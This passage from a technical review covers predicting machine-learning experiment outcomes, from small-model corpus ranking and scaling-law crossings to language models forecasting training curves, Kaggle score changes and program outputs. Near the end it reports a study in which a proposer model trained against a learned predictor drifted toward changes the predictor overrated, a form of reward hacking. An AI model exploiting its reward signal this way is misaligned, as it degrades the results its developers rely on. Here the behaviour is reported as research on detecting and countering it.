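Developers also use small models to choose between bodies of training text, called corpora. In the simplest method, they train one small model on each candidate corpus with the same settings, compare the models' benchmark scores, and train the large model on the corpus that gave the highest score. This assumes that the corpora will rank in the same order for large models as for small ones.

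In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 25 corpora, including popular web collections and versions of them with different filters or mixtures. They trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of corpora, they counted as better the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score over ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

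Ranking the corpora with models of 150 million parameters gave the correct winner in about 80% of pairs, or a Kendall's tau of about 0.6. Each small run took roughly 2% of the compute of a full-size run, so testing all 25 corpora would take a little over half the compute of a single full-size run. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes and extrapolating to the largest. None of them made better decisions than the simple ranking with the same compute.

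The 80% is an average over all pairs, including those between a good corpus and an obviously poor one. It is probably lower among a few strong candidates, because a 1-billion-parameter model's score can vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. It also depends on the benchmark. Runs with about 100,000 times less compute than the target were informative about ARC-Easy, but only the target runs themselves gave much information about BoolQ.

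Scoring the small models by the probability they assign to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, can improve the predictions. With this score, models using only 0.01% of the target's compute were enough to rank more than 80% of pairs of corpora correctly on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests. Accuracy predicted better when the small models approached the target's size, and two mathematics benchmarks remained close to unpredictable with either score. Patel and colleagues report that their proxy metrics ranked the same 25 corpora as well as direct benchmark scores did, with about 10,000 times less compute.

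### Predicting the best mixture

Developers often combine several data sources, and the number of possible mixtures is unlimited. Some methods therefore train small models on a few mixtures, fit a function that predicts the loss from each source's proportion, and look for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

Suppose that small models trained with 10%, 30% and 50% code have losses of 1.06, 1.00 and 1.02 on a validation set. A parabola through these points predicts the lowest loss, 0.9975, at 35% code. This is only 0.0025 lower than the loss at 30%, and two seeds could easily differ by more than that. The fit is therefore good evidence that 10% code is too little, but only weak evidence that 35% is better than 30%. With more data sources, the function has more constants to fit. The best mixture for a small model also may not be the best for a large one.

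### When rankings reverse with scale

Two corpora can change places if one gives better results at first but has a higher floor. For example, the losses after training on corpora A and B could be

A: 0.80 + 0.30/n^0.3

B: 0.75 + 0.36/n^0.3

where n is the number of parameters in units of 100 million. At 100 million parameters, A is ahead with a loss of 1.10 against 1.11. The curves cross at about 184 million, and at a billion parameters B leads by 0.93 to 0.95. A developer who compared the corpora only at 100 million parameters would choose the wrong one.

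Magnusson and colleagues saw many such crossings in their trends but found it hard to separate them from noise. The simple ranking's success suggests that crossings that change the winner are fairly uncommon up to a billion parameters. A fitted law could in principle predict the ones that do occur, but it would have to estimate the floors, which are the least certain part of the fit. The study doesn't show how often rankings reverse between a billion parameters and the much larger sizes many developers train.

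When corpora are compared by loss, the choice of validation text can also reverse the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models scored better at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models scored better at the same loss on computer code. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues accept loss as a substitute for capability only when the training data stays the same, so they recommend their method for comparing model designs, not corpora.

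To choose a corpus, it is safer to compare benchmark scores or answer probabilities at two or more model sizes. If the leading corpora change rank between sizes, or the gap between them is no larger than the difference between random seeds, the developer can train larger models on just those corpora before choosing.

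## Asking a language model to predict the result

Researchers predict how an experiment will turn out from its description, its code and their memory of similar experiments, as well as from numbers. A general-purpose language model can use the same kinds of information. The user gives the model the experiment's plan in a prompt, perhaps with the start of the training curve, and the model returns a predicted score. Unlike the regression language models described earlier, it doesn't first need to be trained on finished runs.

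The table shows what two studies put in their prompts. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked for predictions before any training, while Zhao and colleagues asked for them partway through a run.

| | Before training | After 20% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Description of the task, data files and metric | Description of the task, data and project |
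| Evidence so far | The complete current program and its score | Ten averages from the start of the curve |
| Settings | The proposed change in words, and the exact edits to the code | The logged settings and excerpts of the training code |
| Limits | Time allowed for the run | Planned length of the run |
| Answer requested | The new score, the percentage change and a one-line reason | A low, middle and high value at each of eight later points |

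In one case from Bansal and colleagues' dataset, the current program was a simple text classifier with a loss of 0.432. The proposed change was to add a second model and average the two models' predictions. The forecaster had to predict the loss after the change, which was 0.361. The prompt includes a warning that changes can help, hurt or do nothing.

The low and high values in the other study are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the forecast, so a user can estimate the probability of a given result from them. Suppose the model predicts 2.80, 2.88 and 2.96 for a run's final loss. If the forecast is normally distributed, the outer two values are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 0.06. If the best finished run has a loss of 2.76, the new run has about a 3% chance of beating it, and a rule that stops runs with less than a 5% chance would stop this one. The reliability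 of these ranges varies by model. On reinforcement-learning runs, the true value fell inside the 80% range 85% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but only 69% of the time for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

TEA LEAVES, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, contains 682 public training runs of language models: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 community runs by 184 authors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest. The table gives skill scores for some forecasters, with pretraining and fine-tuning combined under "loss curves".

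| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| NCPL, without the test run's sweep | 0.28 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

A skill of 0.66 means the forecast's error was typically about a third of the last-value baseline's. On loss curves, the language models had a small lead over LC-PFN, the network that extrapolates from the curve alone, but the lead is uncertain because the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage runs from −0.01 to 0.08. LC-PFN is far smaller and can run on an ordinary processor, so it is the better first choice for a smooth loss curve.

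The lead on reward curves is clear but depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the others on loss curves, but its skill on reward curves was −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value. It predicted that rewards would keep rising, and about half of its forecasts were outside the range the run reached.

The language models' gains over LC-PFN came mostly from the runs that LC-PFN forecast badly. On the quarter of runs where LC-PFN did best relative to the last value, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had errors 35% and 71% larger than LC-PFN's. On the other three quarters, their errors were 24% to 47% smaller. Choosing the better method for each run would beat using either one alone, but nobody yet has a way to tell from the start of a curve which method to use.

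All the forecasters did worse on the community runs, largely because the logs are sparse. In those runs, each of the ten averages summarises a median of seven measurements, compared with 59 in the other test sets. Zhao and colleagues thinned the denser curves to match and added similar noise. They fitted the best smooth curve to each complete run, using future values that a forecaster would not have. Thinning and noise reproduced 95% of the difference in fit quality between the community runs and the other test sets, so a better forecaster could recover only part of the lost skill.

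Language models also need less of the curve. One test used 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs and compared every error with that of a baseline that predicts the final loss will equal the loss 20% of the way through the run. After seeing 10% of each run, the two strongest language models had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54, compared with 0.18 for LC-PFN. With no curve at all, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 32% larger than the baseline's, but the model still ranked runs from the same source fairly well, with Spearman correlations of 0.61 to 0.82 between predicted and actual final losses.

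### What the description adds

Adding the settings, description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill on rewards from 0.33 to 0.43 but lowered it on fine-tuning runs by 0.19. This text helped most when the visible part of a pretraining curve was mainly warmup, which makes early progress look slow. It reduced Claude Opus 5's error on those runs by 36%.

The model seems to use much of the text only to identify the kind of run. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each run's text with that of another run from the same source, GPT-5.6 Sol's error changed by about 2%, well within the noise.

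A separate test measured knowledge of training more directly by asking models to match two complete curves from one sweep to the two sets of settings that produced them. The five strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time, and three others did no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also forecast each curve from its first 20% under each set of settings, but matching settings to curves by the smaller forecast error did no better than chance. Knowing what shape a higher learning rate produces is apparently not enough to predict how far the loss will move.

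The models did much better when a description stated a specific change that the curve could not yet show. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models with three learning rates, two schedules for lowering the learning rate at the end, and six seeds. In half of the runs, the code stopped updating the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) from step 150, after the 20% of training shown in the curve. This gave 36 pairs of runs that differed only in the code change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116.

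However, all 36 pairs test the same change, and it is not hard to guess that freezing part of a network early is harmful. The effect was also large compared with the variation between runs that differed only in their seed, which had a standard deviation of 0.006 in one of the researchers' sweeps. The two end-of-training schedules were harder to tell apart. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 73% of 33 pairs comparing them, compared with 45% for the current leader.

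### Related runs and extra tools

Showing the model similar past runs helped more than any other addition. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 runs, found the three whose settings were most similar to the new run's, and added their complete curves to the prompt. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Using three randomly chosen runs cut it by 3%, and using a database of 17 runs cut it by 10%. Neither reduction is distinguishable from no effect. Adding similar runs also more than doubled the error on between 11% and 16% of the forecasts.

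FT-PFN, the numerical forecaster from freeze-thaw optimisation, benefits too. It had a skill of 0.82 when given the same three curves and an encoding of the settings, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory with a good archive could use either model.

The search excluded runs from the new run's own sweep because they can inflate the results, as NCPL's fall from 0.79 to 0.28 showed (0.37 after averaging out some of the retraining noise). Runs from the same sweep also help language models. With a keyword search, retrieval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 42% when it excluded these runs and by 81% when it included them, though the 81% was measured on a slightly smaller set of runs.

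Giving the models tools made little difference. As agents, they could open the files, run Python for up to 20 turns and, in one version, search the literature. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.09 to 0.11 in skill on fine-tuning runs but showed no clear gain elsewhere, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing. An agent cost two to five times as much as a single call, or four to 18 times as much with search, so the money is better spent on logging past runs in detail.

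### Failing runs

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict failures from these logs. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that eventually failed, for example because the loss jumped and never recovered, and matched each with two healthy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave the failing run a higher risk than a healthy one 73% of the time when the log they saw ended 2% of the run's length before the failure, and 61% to 67% of the time when it ended 10% before. LC-PFN and NCPL did no better than chance.

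A practical monitor also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. When limited to one false alarm per five healthy runs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures and boosted trees 41%. A simple threshold on KL divergence (how far a model has moved from its starting version) caught 51%, but the researchers had used the same measure to label 38 of the failures.

Stopping runs on these alarms could waste more computation than it saves. On average, the boosted trees saved 20% of the full length of each failing run but lost 17% of each healthy one. Across the 100 failing and 200 healthy runs in the test, they saved the equivalent of 20 full runs and lost the equivalent of 34. It is therefore better to inspect a run after an alarm than to end it.

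### Choosing which runs to continue

Forecasts were more useful for choosing among the runs in a sweep. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten pretraining sweeps from two public projects, Marin and DCLM. They trained every run to 20% of its full length and then continued only the ones with the best forecasts. With n runs of equal length, continuing m of them takes 0.2 + 0.8m/n of the compute needed to finish all n.

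With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, only one run per sweep needed to continue. The gap between that run's final loss and the best one averaged at most 1% of the sweep's range. To do as well, a rule that continued the runs currently in the lead had to keep a quarter of the runs on Marin and half on DCLM. In a sweep of 12, continuing one run uses about 27% of the full budget and continuing three uses 40%, so continuing one instead of three uses about a third less. Across the real sweeps, using the forecasts instead of that rule saved 33.5% of the budget on Marin and 42.6% on DCLM.

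Ten sweeps are a small sample. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the forecasts were no better than keeping the leading runs. The replay also included only one decision per sweep, at a fixed time.

The same forecasters can help decide which tasks to give autonomous AI research agents. Here they predict the curve of the best result an agent has found so far, which stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. No method predicted a single agent's curve better than assuming it would stay at its last value. But when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the first 20% of every agent's work on each task, its ranking of the tasks by how much improvement remained had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking.

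### Predictions before any training

Some earlier studies asked models to judge research from its description alone. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) asked models which of two ideas would score higher, and *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) asked them what score a method would reach. Bansal and colleagues set out to measure the size of the difference in scores, which a choice between two ideas doesn't show.

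The researchers started from working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to these programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Five models then predicted the result of each change. The researchers analysed 269 of the changes and expressed every score change in units of the standard deviation of the real score changes on the same task.

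| Model | R² | Right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R², here the squared correlation, varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions reached 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. On the dog task, for example, it predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

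All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. This alone is not a reason to scale the predictions up, because any imperfect forecaster underestimates the largest outcomes, which usually result partly from luck or from effects the forecaster could not foresee.

A user who has a prediction and wants to estimate the outcome needs the slope of the actual change against the predicted change. Bansal and colleagues give the slope in the other direction, predicted against actual, which is 0.61 for Claude Opus 5.5. The two least-squares slopes multiply to R², which is 0.49 here, so the slope the user needs is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. An idea with a predicted gain of one standard deviation therefore gained roughly 0.8 standard deviations on average. For Kimi K3, the figure is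 about 0.6. Both figures are below 1, so users would get more accurate estimates by shrinking the predictions than by enlarging them.

The three strongest models predicted results better with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Showing the edited code along with the idea also seemed to help these three, though most of the differences were within the noise. The researchers ran each idea only once, so the highest R² a perfect forecaster could reach is unknown.

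Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated that limit in a similar test in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark measures how efficiently a model designs a series of experiments, and they reused 1,173 of those experiments from 120 attempts at four research tasks. The forecaster received the task, the next experiment and the scores of the earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each forecast's error by the average change between successive scores in that attempt and capped the result at 2.

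Repeating the latest score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate the unavoidable error, the researchers ran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. Even a forecaster that knew the true average score would have had an error of 0.211. The newest models' error was about 0.41, roughly halfway between that and the error from repeating the latest score. If scores had been changing by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, the models' predictions would have been off by about 0.008, compared with about 0.011 for repeating the best score.

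### Models trained on past experiments

A language model fine-tuned on logged experiments can match much larger general models at predicting the results of similar experiments. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on 918 past runs in a little over an hour on one graphics card. Its skill was 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning, compared with 0.70 and 0.56 for Claude Opus 5. On one group of runs, the error fell from 0.087 to 0.035 when the answer format was changed so that the model predicted the ratio of each future loss to the last visible one instead of the loss itself.

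On rewards, the small model's skill was −0.33. A later version, trained longer and on more data, had a skill of 0.22 on a different set of reinforcement-learning runs. The results on loss curves may also be partly due to training on runs related to the test runs. The researchers removed the test sweeps from the training data, but a broader check of names and settings linked 462 of the 918 runs to a test run in some way.

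In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict everything a machine-learning program would print, including error messages and the final score. They trained it on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written and run for 17 Kaggle tasks. More than half of these programs had crashed, so a large part of the model's task is predicting crashes.

On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general model. Its predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of the programs that produced a score. That tolerance is generous, because any prediction from 0.855 to 0.945 counts as correct for a program with an accuracy of 0.90. A simple guess based on typical scores for the task was right 55.2% of the time. The model was worst at predicting which programs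 would run out of time. On three tasks it had not trained on, its predicted output matched the real output only 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the general model.

### Recall of published results

Language models are trained on public text, including papers, training logs and discussions of competitions, so a correct prediction may repeat a published result. A forecast can legitimately draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that too high a learning rate makes training unstable. Recalling the outcome of the test experiment shouldn't count, because recall won't help predict an experiment that nobody has run.

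Zhao and colleagues fixed their main test sets before evaluating any model and kept the test sweeps out of the data for their own trained predictors. A commercial model could still have seen the results during its training, because most of the test runs come from public projects. The researchers found no link between the age of a community run and the forecast error. But the makers of GPT-5.6 Sol had not documented when its training data end, and the test could detect only large changes in error, of 27% to 52% per year of age.

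Other results from the study make recall an unlikely explanation for most of the skill on loss curves. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better there with only the ten averaged values than with the full description, and it would be hard to recognise a particular run from those values. It had a skill of 0.74 on the 129 later runs from new contributors. The researchers had trained the runs with frozen embeddings themselves, so there were no published results to recall. Recall is harder to rule out for the other rewards, where the description did help.

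The ideas in the study by Bansal and colleagues were new, so their exact results were not online, but the competitions were public and people have discussed which methods work for them. One proposal, for a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, was to add a column showing whether the giver's name is known. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real gain was 2.75. A careful reader could infer that a known giver usually means a successful request, but the model's training data could also have included this fact. Bansal and colleagues did not test for recall. Renaming the tasks and columns would be one way to do so.

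Jaffe and Sherburn took the strongest precaution by writing new tasks and keeping them private. The forecasters' training data may still have included similar experiments, and outsiders can't check the tasks or repeat the test. Ko and colleagues removed exact and near copies of the test programs from their training data, but deliberately used the same tasks for training and testing. Their results on three tasks left out of training are a better guide to performance on new tasks, although the web text used to train the original model may have included those three as well.

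A laboratory can test a language model most convincingly on its own unpublished experiments. It can record the model's predictions before the runs start, then compare them with the results and with a simple baseline. A few dozen experiments are enough to show whether a model is useful, but too few to measure a small difference between two models.

### When to rank and when to run

Ranking ideas by predicted gain is most useful when there are many more ideas than can be tested. If predicted and actual gains are jointly normal, the top-ranked idea's gain is on average √R² times the best idea's, with both measured from the average idea. With 20 ideas, the best is about 1.87 standard deviations above average. At an R² of 0.49, the top-ranked idea would be about 1.31 standard deviations above average, as good as the best of six or seven ideas chosen at random. At Kimi K3's R² of 0.13, it would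 be about 0.67 above average, better than the best of two random ideas but worse than the best of three.

These figures are probably optimistic for a real project. Half of the ideas in Bansal and colleagues' test were meant to make the score worse, which widened the range of outcomes. Serious attempts at improvement would more often have similar results, which are harder to tell apart in advance. The programs in the test also had to finish within 15 minutes, and it is often simpler to run a program that short than to predict its result.

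If a predictor gives a confidence, it can help an agent decide which ideas to run. Ko and colleagues measure confidence as the probability that the model gives to its most likely outcome, such as a clean finish or a particular error. The agent runs the program if this probability is below 50%, and otherwise accepts the predicted output and continues. The agent also runs any program with a predicted score better than the best so far, because it will submit only a program with a score from a real run.

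This rule cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40% in five kinds of search, compared with running every program the search selected. Four of the five also placed slightly higher on the competition leaderboards with the rule, but most of these differences were within the noise.

When a search optimises against the predictor, it is especially important to run real experiments on the ideas with the best predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model learned to propose changes to how language models are trained, and its reward was the gain that a second model predicted. The second model based its predictions on records of real experiments in its prompt.

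With a fixed set of 100 records, the predictor correctly ordered 72% of pairs of proposals early in training but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. The proposals had shifted towards changes that the predictor overrated. It predicted that one harmful optimizer change would help, and by the middle of training that change made up 79% of the proposals for one family of models. When the researchers periodically ran some of the top-rated proposals and added the real results to the records, the predictor still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at the end. When they ran randomly chosen proposals instead, the final models improved less, because the random choices often missed the overrated proposals.

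Small predicted differences need to be checked with real runs, usually more than one. If a language model predicts a gain of 0.2 points and two seeds of the same configuration typically differ by 0.3, neither the prediction nor a single run can show whether the gain is real. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human researchers in their study measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.
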